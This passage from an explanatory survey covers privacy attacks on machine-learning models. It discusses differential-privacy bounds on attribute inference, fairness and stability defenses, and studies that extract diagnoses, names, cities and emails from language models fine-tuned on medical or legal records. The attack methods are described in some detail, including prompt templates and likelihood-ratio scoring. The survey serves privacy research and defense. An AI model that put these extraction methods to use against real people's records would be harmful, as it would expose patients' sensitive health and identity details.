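In the hospital's hypothetical experiment, the API raised an attacker's precision from 60% with imputation alone to 75% for patients in the training data, but only to 64% for patients left out. Attribute advantage is the 11-point gap between the two groups, while Jayaraman and Evans count the full 15-point gain over imputation. Differential privacy limits this gap but not the other four points, which come from patterns the model learned from all the patients together.

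### The guarantee

Differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, which must include some randomness, so that the same records could produce many different models. Let S and S′ be two data sets that are identical except for one person's record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible models,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

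The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probabilities, and smaller values give more privacy. The second parameter, δ (delta), allows a small chance that this limit fails, often 0.00001 or less.

Suppose an attacker knows every other patient's record, and everything about the former hospital patient except her ethnicity. S is the data set in which she is Hispanic and S′ the one in which she is not. By Bayes' rule, once the attacker has seen the trained model,

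odds after = odds before × Pr(model | Hispanic) / Pr(model | not Hispanic).

If δ is zero, the fraction on the right is between 1/e^ε and e^ε, so the model can raise or lower the attacker's odds by at most a factor of e^ε.

If the attacker is already 60% sure from everyone else's data that she is Hispanic, the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With an ε of 0.5, the model can multiply those odds by at most 1.65, which raises them to 2.47, or a probability of about 71%. The table shows the limit for other values of ε, and for an attacker who starts at 6%.

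| ε | Multiplies the odds by at most | Starting from 60% | Starting from 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 62% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 71% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% | 15% |
| 3 | 20 | 97% | 56% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These limits hold however many queries the attacker sends, and even if the attacker can read the model's weights.

*Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often report a weaker form of the guarantee, which covers adding or removing a record but not changing one. Changing a record amounts to removing it and adding another, which doubles ε. If the hospital reports an ε of 0.5 in this form, the attacker's certainty could rise from 60% to 80%.

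### The guarantee does nothing about the 60%

The attacker in this calculation reached 60% using the other patients' records. A real outsider doesn't have those records and might start from the base rate of 28%. By querying the model, the outsider might learn that most patients like the target are Hispanic and become 60% sure that the target is too. This multiplies the odds by almost four, although an ε of 0.5 appears to allow a factor of only 1.65.

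The guarantee still holds, because the outsider would have learned almost the same thing if the hospital had left her out or recorded a different ethnicity. But the calculated limit on the odds doesn't cover everything that an attacker who knows little about the population can learn. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that such limits require the unknown records to be independent of each other. The records aren't independent for this outsider, who doesn't yet know how ethnicity relates to diagnosis, because each Hispanic patient with a given diagnosis makes it more likely that the next patient with that diagnosis is Hispanic too.

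Relatives in the data cause a similar problem, because changing a husband's and a wife's records together doubles ε. For a pattern that depends on 1,000 patients, ε would be multiplied by 1,000, and the guarantee would no longer limit anything.

Templ and colleagues apply this argument to synthetic data. If age, education and disease are closely related in a population, data released with differential privacy may still show the relation, and an attacker can use it to infer a person's disease from their age and education. Cormode's noisy census counts are an example. Templ and colleagues add that the noise needed for a strict guarantee can make the data useless for analysis.

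*Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes another proposed definition of privacy, attribute privacy, which protects a property of the whole data set, such as the share of people with a sensitive value. It would hide how many of the hospital's patients are Hispanic, but hiding one patient's ethnicity is a different aim.

### Limits that depend on the attacker's best guess

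Yeom and colleagues proved that membership advantage can't exceed e^ε − 1, and the same limit applies to attribute advantage. This limit is loose, allowing an advantage of 0.65 when ε is 0.5. When ε is above about 0.69, the limit exceeds 1, the maximum possible advantage. A tighter limit for membership inference, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), is 0.24 when ε is 0.5.

More recent work limits the attacker's success directly, starting from b, the success of the best guess without the model. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that

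success ≤ 1 − f(b),

where f(b) is the smallest share of members that any membership test could miss while wrongly flagging a share b of non-members. With an ε of 0.5 and a best guess that is right 60% of the time, this allows a success rate of 76%. Swanberg and colleagues reduce it to 71% with the formula

success ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/b),

which is the odds calculation in another form. They also extend it to attacks on many people at once. If an attacker could guess the ethnicity of each of 100 unrelated patients with 60% certainty, a model with an ε of 0.5 would leave less than a 5% chance of being right about 80 or more of them.

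The result depends on which attacker the developer assumes. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a model trained on medical records that include HIV status. A marketer with no particular target might guess from the share of the population with HIV, while a journalist could look up a patient's demographics and make a better guess. The researchers warn that an organization could make its risk look small by choosing too low a baseline.

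They applied their method to the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has an ε of 10.6. A standard calculation puts the upper limit on an attack's improvement over the baseline at more than 99 percentage points. Their method puts it at 52 points in the worst case, and at less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

The figure for the rare disease is less reassuring than it looks. Answering "no" for everyone is already 99.99% accurate, so even a perfect attack could improve accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. For rare conditions, the limit on the odds for a particular person is more informative.

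### Protecting only the sensitive attribute

Ordinary differential privacy hides everything about a person's record, including whether it exists. Mahloujifar and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee called *feature differential privacy*. The developer declares some attributes public, and the guarantee applies only to pairs of data sets that differ in one record's remaining attributes. The hospital could declare everything public except ethnicity.

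Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that, for the same privacy parameters, this gives the same limit on attribute inference as full differential privacy. If the best guess from the public attributes has success rate b, an attack that uses the model has a success rate of at most 1 − f(b). Like the other limits, this one does not lower b.

The researchers split the model's training error into a part they can calculate from the public attributes and a remainder that also depends on the private ones. The model needs less noise because they add it only to what the model learns from the remainder.

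Their most striking result came from training an image generator on animal faces at an ε of 8, treating a blurred version of each picture as public. This reduced the difference between generated and real pictures, on a standard measure, from 286.7 with full differential privacy to 101.9. The gain was smaller on an advertising data set whose public attributes contained little useful information by themselves.

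The weaker guarantee does not protect against membership inference. An outsider might still find out that the woman had been a patient at the hospital, which she may consider more private than her ethnicity. An outsider can also infer the private attribute from the public ones, just as someone may recognize the owner of an unusual car from a picture with the license plate blurred.

### Private training on hospital and census records

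Models usually learn in many small steps, each based on a random batch of records. DP-SGD, the most common form of private training, limits how much any single record can influence a step and adds random noise to the result. Jayaraman and Evans trained their hospital and census networks with DP-SGD, using ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and repeated their white-box attack. The table shows the attack's precision when it uses only the neurons and the attacker has records from all hospitals or areas.

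| Attacker's records | Hispanic patients, ordinary training | Hispanic patients, private training | Asian people, ordinary training | Asian people, private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 49% | 49% | 85% | 88% |
| 500 | 52% | 48% | 82% | 85% |
| 50 | 47% | 46% | 67% | 76% |

On the hospital data, private training did not change the attack's results by more than the error margins. On the census data, the attack did slightly better against the private model. The ten most useful neurons had an average correlation of 0.38 with being Asian, up from 0.29. Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may have strengthened this correlation by accident.

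The same experiment shows why the two measures disagree. Against the private hospital model, precision was 49% for patients in the training data and 48% for others, an attribute advantage of only 0.01. But for an attacker with 50 records, inference from the neurons was 22 points more precise than imputation and 18 points more precise than picking patients at random.

Private training had little leakage from individual records to prevent, so the result is not evidence that it failed. Jayaraman and Evans report these results only for attackers with white-box access, so the effect on an attacker using the API is unknown.

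Private training cut the hospital network's accuracy in predicting new patients' procedures from 46% to 30%. The census network was right on 86% of new records with or without private training. The hospital task has 100 classes and the census task has only two, which leaves far fewer examples of each class in the hospital data.

In 2019, Jayaraman and Evans concluded that differentially private training rarely offers an acceptable compromise between privacy and accuracy on complex tasks. Strong guarantees made models useless, and settings that kept models accurate gave almost meaningless guarantees. One deep learning system in their survey had an ε of 369,200. However, the attacks they tried revealed much less than these weak guarantees would allow.

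Better calculations of the risk have since reduced the loss of accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues calculated tighter limits on the risk, which let them add about 20% less noise for the same level of risk. In one test, they allowed an attack to beat its baseline by at most 15 percentage points. A text classifier was 70% accurate with their method, up from 52% with an older way of calculating the risk.

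### Removing the most exposed records

A developer could instead attack their own model, delete the records of the people the attack exposes, and retrain. Jayaraman and Evans tried this with the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had identified and imputation had missed, about 39 in each run. After they removed these patients' records and retrained the hospital model, about 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 other patients were newly exposed.

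The attack's overall precision hardly changed either. For an attacker with 500 records, it went from 52% to 54% when the attack used the neurons' output alone, and from 62% to 58% when it multiplied that output by the imputation probability. Both changes were within the error margins.

The model had evidently learned enough from other patients to expose people who were not in its training data. About 16 of the removed patients were no longer exposed, but training is partly random, so retraining without removing anyone might also have protected some of them. That comparison would have shown how many.

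### Making predictions independent of the attribute

Other defenses, such as rounding confidence scores and balancing correlations with BCorr, change what the model's answers reveal about anyone, whether or not that person was in the training data. A stricter defense makes the predictions statistically independent of the sensitive attribute, which fairness researchers call *demographic parity*. For example, a model that predicts income class must predict a high income for the same share of men and women.

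Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, show how this limits an attacker who sees only the predicted label. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, so that guessing the same value for everyone scores 50%. Suppose the model predicts a high income for 25% of men and 9% of women. An attacker who guesses "man" for every high income and "woman" for every low one is right about 25% of the men and 91% of the women, a balanced accuracy of 58%. In general, the best such attack reaches

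(1 + gap) / 2,

where the gap is the difference between the two shares, here 0.16. If the gap is zero, the label reveals nothing about the person's sex.

The researchers tested two training methods as defenses on Adult and on a survey of patients' use of medical services. One method adds demographic parity as a constraint. The other trains a second network to guess the sensitive attribute from the main model's predictions, and trains the main model to make those guesses fail. Without either defense, attacks that used confidence scores had a balanced accuracy of 61% for race and 68% for sex on Adult. Both methods reduced the balanced accuracy of the attacks they were tested against to about 50%.

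The constraint reduced the model's accuracy by 15% on Adult and 5% on the medical survey. The second method also made the models considerably less accurate. A loss is hard to avoid when the label is related to the sensitive attribute, because the developer is preventing the model from using a real difference.

A weaker fairness rule, *equalized odds*, did not stop the attack. It requires the model to make errors at the same rates for men and women with the same true label. A perfect model meets this condition, but if more men than women have high incomes, its predictions still reveal something about a person's sex. In *DIKAIOS*, Aalmoes and colleagues had also found that the protection fairness methods gave varied greatly with how common the sensitive value was in the data.

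The protection from demographic parity also depends on the attacker seeing only the prediction. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have a degree, and a model predicts a high income only for men with a degree and women without one. It predicts a high income for half of each sex, so demographic parity holds. But anyone who knows whether a person has a degree can tell their sex from the prediction. Aalmoes and colleagues left race and sex out of the model's inputs, which rules out this extreme case. An attacker who knows part of the record could still combine it with the prediction to infer race or sex.

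### Keeping predictions stable around each person

*Robust Privacy*, first released in January 2026, proposes a defense that requires no retraining. When someone submits a record, the service adds random noise to thousands of copies of it, runs the model on each and returns the most common label. A statistical test then gives a distance within which any other record would, with 99% confidence, have received the same label. An attacker who sees only the label can't distinguish the person's record from others within that distance.

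The researchers tested this on a model that flags patients as high-risk, using 100,000 insurance records. The attacker knows that a patient was flagged and knows everything in the record except age. Keeping the other attributes fixed, the attacker searches for the lowest age, up to 60, at which the model still flags the patient. The true age could then be anywhere from that age to 60.

| Noise added to the copies | Median range of possible ages | Model's accuracy |
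|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 years | 100% |
| Medium | 27.7 years | 92.9% |
| Strong | 30.0 years | 84.2% |

These figures come from tests with 5,000 copies per prediction. Using more copies made the model more accurate and widened the range of ages, but required more computation for each prediction.

The protection is modest for the accuracy lost. With strong noise, the attacker's range grew by 6.5 years while the model lost 16 points of accuracy. An attacker who knows the ages of typical high-risk patients could narrow the range further, because the ages within it are not equally likely. For a yes-or-no attribute such as ethnicity in the hospital example, the defense works only if the record gets the same label with either value. The service must also withhold its confidence scores, which could still differ between the two versions of the record.

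The researchers present this defense as an addition to differential privacy because it protects the person whose record someone submits, while private training protects the people in the training data. They also tested it against a different attack, which reconstructs typical faces from an image classifier. Stable predictions cut that attack's success rate from 73% to 21% while the classifier remained 98.4% accurate. DP-SGD reduced accuracy to 61.7% for similar protection.

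Stable predictions do not stop an attacker from copying the model's general behavior through many queries. The attacker could then learn from the copy how the sensitive attribute relates to the others, and guess that attribute for people who were never in the training data.

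## Language models fine-tuned on personal records

An organization that needs a specialized language model usually takes one that another developer has trained on a vast amount of general text and trains it further on its own documents, which is called fine-tuning. Hospitals have reason to do this with patient records, because general models handle specialized medical tasks less well. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of Llemr, a language model that its developers trained on sequences of clinical events to answer questions about health records.

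The hospital's classifier takes a patient's ethnicity as an input and predicts an operation, so an attacker has to work backwards from the operation to the ethnicity. A language model learns to predict each word of a text from the words before it, so a model fine-tuned on patients' notes learns to predict the diagnoses in them. The classifier estimates Pr(y | v, t), while the language model estimates Pr(t | v) directly. The attacker therefore doesn't need the true label, which most attacks on classifiers require.

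Imputation also estimates Pr(t | v), so a language model fine-tuned on medical notes is in effect an imputation model that anyone with access can query. Its correct answers may only reflect what is true of patients in general, or they may come from one person's note, since language models can memorize passages and repeat them word for word. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) proposes tests for telling these cases apart. Most such tests compare the model with another model.

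### Choosing a model for comparison

The simplest baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. It has never processed the private records, so its correct answers must come from general knowledge or the attacker's prompt.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, show why this baseline is necessary. They fine-tuned several models on 26,306 German hospital reports to write follow-up plans. Their attacker gives a model the 50 tokens (words or parts of words) before a person's name in a report, plus the first letter of the name, and lets the model continue. The smallest Llama model completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards. But a larger Llama model fell from 83 to 48, and Gemma 3 12B, the largest model in the test, fell from 90 to 70. Without the baseline, all 70 of those names would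 look like leaks. The untuned model presumably guessed common names or copied names from earlier in the passage.

Subtracting the untuned model's score still doesn't isolate the leak from one person's record, because fine-tuning also teaches the model about patients in general. A stricter comparison uses a second model, fine-tuned on similar records that don't include the person. Suppose an outsider knows that one of the hospital's patients has hypertension and wants to know whether her note also mentions osteoarthritis. Three models might give that word these probabilities:

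| Model | Probability of "osteoarthritis" |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuned on other patients' notes | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the hospital's notes | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning on the hospital's notes made the word four times as likely, but fine-tuning on anyone's notes would have made it twice as likely. Her own note can explain at most the remaining factor of two, and the notes of other patients at the same hospital may explain some of that.

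The choice of comparison model also affects how well an attack works. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) tested membership inference on three models and three data sets, using either the untuned model or a model fine-tuned on similar data for comparison. At a false-positive rate of 1%, using the model fine-tuned on similar data found more members in six of the nine cases. In one case, with medical instructions, it found 41% of members, against 24% with the untuned model. On a set of health care data, neither comparison found more than 3%.

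### Guessing a diagnosis from a few known terms

Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Fragments to Facts*, studied an attacker who knows a few medical terms from a patient's note, perhaps from social media, and wants to know whether the note contains another term. They fine-tuned language models on 948 doctor-patient conversations to write summaries. A program then extracted the names of diseases, symptoms and drugs from each conversation. The attacker puts the known terms into a sentence about the patient's medical summary, ends it with "also includes", and reads off the probability the model assigns to the candidate term coming next.

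The first attack divides the target model's probability for the term by the probability from a comparison model, which was fine-tuned on similar notes but not this patient's. In the osteoarthritis example, this *likelihood ratio* is 0.4/0.2 = 2. A higher ratio is stronger evidence that the term is in the note.

The ratio can mislead if the two terms often occur together, so a second attack, PRISM, also takes into account how strongly they are associated in general. The attacker measures this with w, the average probability from three models that nobody has fine-tuned on the notes. If r is the likelihood ratio and β is the attacker's prior belief that the note was in the training data, the updated belief is

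m = βr / (βr + (1 − β)/r).

If s is the comparison model's probability, the score can be written as

score = s + (w − s)/m.

In the example, with β at 0.5 and w at 0.1%, m is 0.8 and the score is 0.075%. If the ratio had been 1, the score would have been zero, so a higher ratio raises the score here, as it should. But if the untuned models assign the term a higher probability than the comparison model does, w − s is positive and a higher ratio lowers the score. The score also only approaches w as the ratio grows, and w contains no information about the patient's own note. Rosenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that the method rests on many approximations. They also tested it on a toy language model with an alphabet of four to seven letters, where it almost always beat the plain ratio.

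For comparison, they trained a classifier on all three probabilities, using labeled examples that a real attacker would not have. The table shows true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 2%, where random guessing would also give a true-positive rate of 2%.

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 5.3% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| PRISM | 4.4% | 4.3% | 4.2% |
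| Classifier with labeled examples | 6.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |

With the best result, 9.5%, 83% of the attacker's positive guesses would be correct if half of the candidate terms were in the note, but only 20% would be correct if one in 20 was. An attacker testing a long list of possible conditions is closer to the second case.

The likelihood ratio was better at detecting rare terms. Nearly half of the distinct terms occurred only once in the training data, and for these the likelihood ratio had a true-positive rate of 17.5% against the Llama model, compared with 2.5% for terms that occurred more often. PRISM did worse on the rare terms, with a rate of 2.8% compared with 5.6% for the others.

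The attacks did worse on legal text than on medical text. When the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on summaries of New York criminal cases instead of medical data, the AUC of the likelihood ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.61, and PRISM's fell from 0.66 to 0.55. They suggest that legal terms are common in ordinary text, so fine-tuning changes their probabilities less.

The attacker in these tests knows little about the patient but needs an API that returns probabilities and enough similar notes to fine-tune a comparison model. Someone with such notes could also impute the missing term from them, and Rosenblatt and colleagues don't report how well the comparison model would do on its own.

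### Does the attack connect the term to the patient?

In the positive examples, the candidate term and the known terms came from the same note in the training data. For the negative examples, Rosenblatt and colleagues drew candidate terms from notes outside the fine-tuning data. The two kinds of example therefore differ both in whether the term belongs to the patient and in whether the model was trained on the note the term came from. A model could do well on this test by becoming more likely to produce every term in its training notes, whichever patient the attacker asked about.

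One of their experiments suggests that this may have happened. They replaced 75% of the terms the attacker knew with wrong ones and repeated the attacks on a Llama model fine-tuned for a single pass through the training data. PRISM's AUC fell only from 0.68 to 0.65 and the classifier's from 0.66 to 0.61, while the likelihood ratio's stayed at 0.54. An attack that barely depends on the facts about a patient can't be revealing much that is specific to that patient, though they regard the small drop as a strength because the attack still works when the attacker is mostly wrong about the patient. The likelihood ratio's unchanged AUC is weaker evidence either way, because it was already close to chance.

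Results for rare terms have the same ambiguity. If "brachial plexopathy" appears in only one of 948 notes, a high likelihood ratio may show that someone in the data has this nerve condition. The attacker learns whose note it is only if the ratio is higher when computed with that patient's known terms than with another patient's.

Memorization probably explains little of PRISM's success. Models memorize more when they train repeatedly on the same data, and the likelihood ratio's AUC against the Llama model rose from 0.54 after one pass to 0.64 after ten or more. PRISM's AUC barely changed, from 0.68 to 0.67. PRISM may have relied mainly on how common a term is, which the attacker could learn from an untuned model.

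*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that members and non-members in common membership-inference test sets for language models differ so much, for instance in date, that an attacker can tell them apart without querying the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked several newer test sets and found severe differences of this kind in most. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that evaluating an attack requires properly sampled non-members. A similar check on *Fragments to Facts* would rank the candidate terms using only their probability in an untuned model.

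A direct test would keep the term the same and change the patient. The attacker would ask about brachial plexopathy using the known terms of the patient who has it, and then using the known terms of another patient in the training data who doesn't have it. If the ratio is equally high for both, the attack has detected only that the model was trained on the term.

### The same attack after private fine-tuning

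Rosenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller Llama model with differential privacy (ε = 3). At a false-positive rate of 2%, the likelihood ratio found 0.9% of the true terms, which is worse than guessing, and its AUC was 0.51. PRISM found 4.0%, with an AUC of 0.54, and the classifier found 4.4%, with an AUC of 0.64.

The researchers take the last two results as a sign that some vulnerability remains. But these results could also come from the probabilities that PRISM and the classifier use from models that had no access to the patient's note. The classifier could have learned from its labeled examples that common terms are more often correct. Only the likelihood ratio directly measures what the target model adds to the comparison model, and private training reduced its performance to chance.

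On two standard measures of summary quality, the private model kept only about 15% and 29% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues had mixed results with ε between 2 and 8. On the hospital reports, private training made the model produce names from the data more than 60% less often, but the training was unstable and its results varied widely from run to run.

### Patients with and without the diagnosis

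Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, provide much of the control that *Fragments to Facts* lacks. They continued training a Qwen model on 378,035 notes on 26,948 patients of American family doctors, with the names left in. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they chose 400 patients: 100 for each combination of having or not having the diagnosis and being in or out of the training data. They matched the groups by age, sex and number of notes.

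The attacker gives the model some facts about a patient, and the model writes a clinical note. A second language model, with some human checking, determines whether the note attributes the diagnosis to the patient. The table shows the average AUC for patients in the training data and how far it exceeds the AUC for patients left out of it.

| What the attacker knows | AUC, patients in the training data | Difference from patients left out |
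|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The same, with the name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| The same, with the name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Name, date of birth, and the date, doctor and place of the latest visit | 0.74 | 0.22 |

The attack was hardly better than chance when the attacker knew only public facts. When the attacker knew the details from an appointment reminder, the AUC reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, which was 0.29 and 0.32 higher, respectively, than for patients left out of training. Depression was much harder to infer, with an AUC of 0.58. Because the training data included patients both with and without each diagnosis, the attack could not succeed just by detecting that the model was trained on the word "HIV". The results are therefore good evidence that a language model can reveal a diagnosis from a particular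 person's record.

The appointment details may work so well because the notes in this data set begin with them, so the attacker's prompt looks like the opening of a real note. Given those details, the model copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from the patient's own notes in 96% of cases, often combining passages from several visits. However, 36% of the copied tokens were harmless standard phrases, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

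The figures for single diagnoses need caution. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated them only from generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which were about a third of the notes on average for abortion and HIV. Nearly half of the patients in the HIV test had HIV, compared with about 1% of those in the training data. If the attack identified 60% of patients with HIV and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, 98% of the patients it flagged in the test would have HIV, but only 38% of those it flagged among all the patients in the training data would. The developers also trained the model on notes with names and dates intact, and a hospital that removed them before training would probably expose its patients less.

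### From a name to a redacted record

Furukawa and Oprea (2026) varied the attacker's knowledge more widely in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*. Their attacker always knows the person's name and wants to learn their home city, email address and date of birth.

The researchers invented the users to avoid exposing real people. They used a language model to extend each of a set of medical and legal questions from Reddit into a longer conversation, in which the user asks for help with a task such as writing an email to a doctor. Each invented user appears in two or three conversations on average. The personal details are in the assistant's replies, which fine-tuning trains the model to write. This makes a leak more likely than in Szep and colleagues' experiment, where names appeared only in the input.

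The attacker writes an unfinished sentence, such as "The date of birth of Todd Vasquez is", and collects the most probable endings. Big cities would crowd out the right answer, so for cities and birth dates the attack reorders the best candidates by

log Pr(candidate | sentence with the name) − log Pr(candidate | sentence without the name).

Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 2% with or without the name, and Gainesville 0.3% with the name but 0.02% without it. Gainesville moves ahead of Chicago because the name makes it 15 times as likely. This factor of 15 is another likelihood ratio, but both probabilities come from the target model, so the attacker doesn't need a second model. With only a name, the method included the right city in its list of 50 candidates for 15.7% of medical users, compared with 8.6% for the best standard search method.

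The next table covers a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the medical conversations. It shows how often the right answer was among the 50 candidates. "Gain" is the percentage-point difference from the untuned model.

| Known besides the name | City | Gain, city | Email | Birth date | Gain, birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.7% | 4.7 | 15.9% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| Personal attributes such as age, sex and race | 20.9% | 8.5 | 21.1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
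| A few keywords about the symptoms | 19.8% | 7.6 | 21.0% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 20.0% | 7.9 | 20.7% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Topic and format of the data, nothing about the person | 22.3% | 14.7 | 21.1% | 0.2% | 0.2 |
| The whole record without identifiers | 22.6% | 14.6 | 20.8% | 2.6% | 2.6 |

For email addresses, the gain was 8.0 points with the name alone, 9.8 with keywords and 11.8 with the redacted record.

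Furukawa and Oprea conclude that partial knowledge about the target can help the attacker. But an attacker who knew only the person's name and the format of the conversations, and filled in a generic complaint such as a headache, recovered cities and email addresses about as often as one who had the person's whole redacted record. For these two facts, imitating the format of the training data seems to matter more than knowing anything about the person beyond the name. The larger gain for cities is also partly due to the untuned model doing worse with these two kinds of prompt than with the others.

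Furukawa and Oprea treat the gain over the untuned model as evidence of memorization, but some of it may come from patterns in the data. The tuned model could have learned which cities are common among the invented users, or how the researchers' program builds an email address from a name. Testing the attack on invented users left out of the training data would show how much of the gain comes from such patterns, but they don't report doing this. They also found no consistent link between how often a detail appeared in the training data and how often the attack recovered it, although every detail appeared fewer than ten times.

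Random guessing could recover birth dates more often than these attacks did. If the users' birth dates were spread evenly over 50 years, 50 random dates would include the right one about 0.3% of the time, slightly more often than the attack that used only a name. An attacker who knows someone's exact age has only about 365 dates to choose from, so 50 random guesses would succeed for about 14% of people, compared with 1.5% for the attack that used age and other personal attributes.

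Comparison with the untuned model matters even more for the legal conversations. Given only a name, the attack found the right city for 36% of legal users, more than twice the rate for medical users. But the untuned model was already right for 30%, because the legal users were concentrated in fewer cities, so the gain was only 5.6 points.

At least 49 of the answers in a list of 50 candidates are wrong. When the attacker had only a name and was limited to five candidates, the attack on medical users included the right city for 2.5% of them and the right email address for 4.6%. Larger models may leak more. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five candidates, fine-tuning did not increase email recovery for a model with 3 billion parameters, but increased it by 4.8 percentage points for one with 7 billion and 13.8 points for one with 14 billion.

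The attack needs an API that returns the probabilities of possible next tokens, and not every service provides these. The researchers also tried it on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose API returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. Knowing only a person's name and using 50 candidates, they recovered 8.1% of cities and 13.2% of email addresses, compared with 2.9% and 5.5% before fine-tuning.

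Developers can also remove personal details before fine-tuning, but automatic tools make mistakes. The tool that Furukawa and Oprea tested found every email address but missed 38% of locations, and it mislabeled medication quantities as dates. A model fine-tuned on the cleaned medical data left placeholders in more than a third of the replies that needed a personal detail.

### Inference from a person's own writing

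A chatbot can also infer personal traits from someone's writing, even if no model was trained on that person's data. The attacker pastes in the person's online comments and asks the chatbot for their age, income or place of birth. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial comments. GPT-4o inferred such attributes correctly 71% of the time, compared with about 14% for random guessing. This is imputation, with the person's writing as the known attributes and the chatbot's general knowledge in place of an auxiliary data set. Private training can't prevent this, but people can change what they post. When Yan and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the revealing parts of the comments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 27%. The company that runs a chatbot can make the same inferences from its users'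 conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable* (2026) examines when users accept this as personalization and when it worries them.
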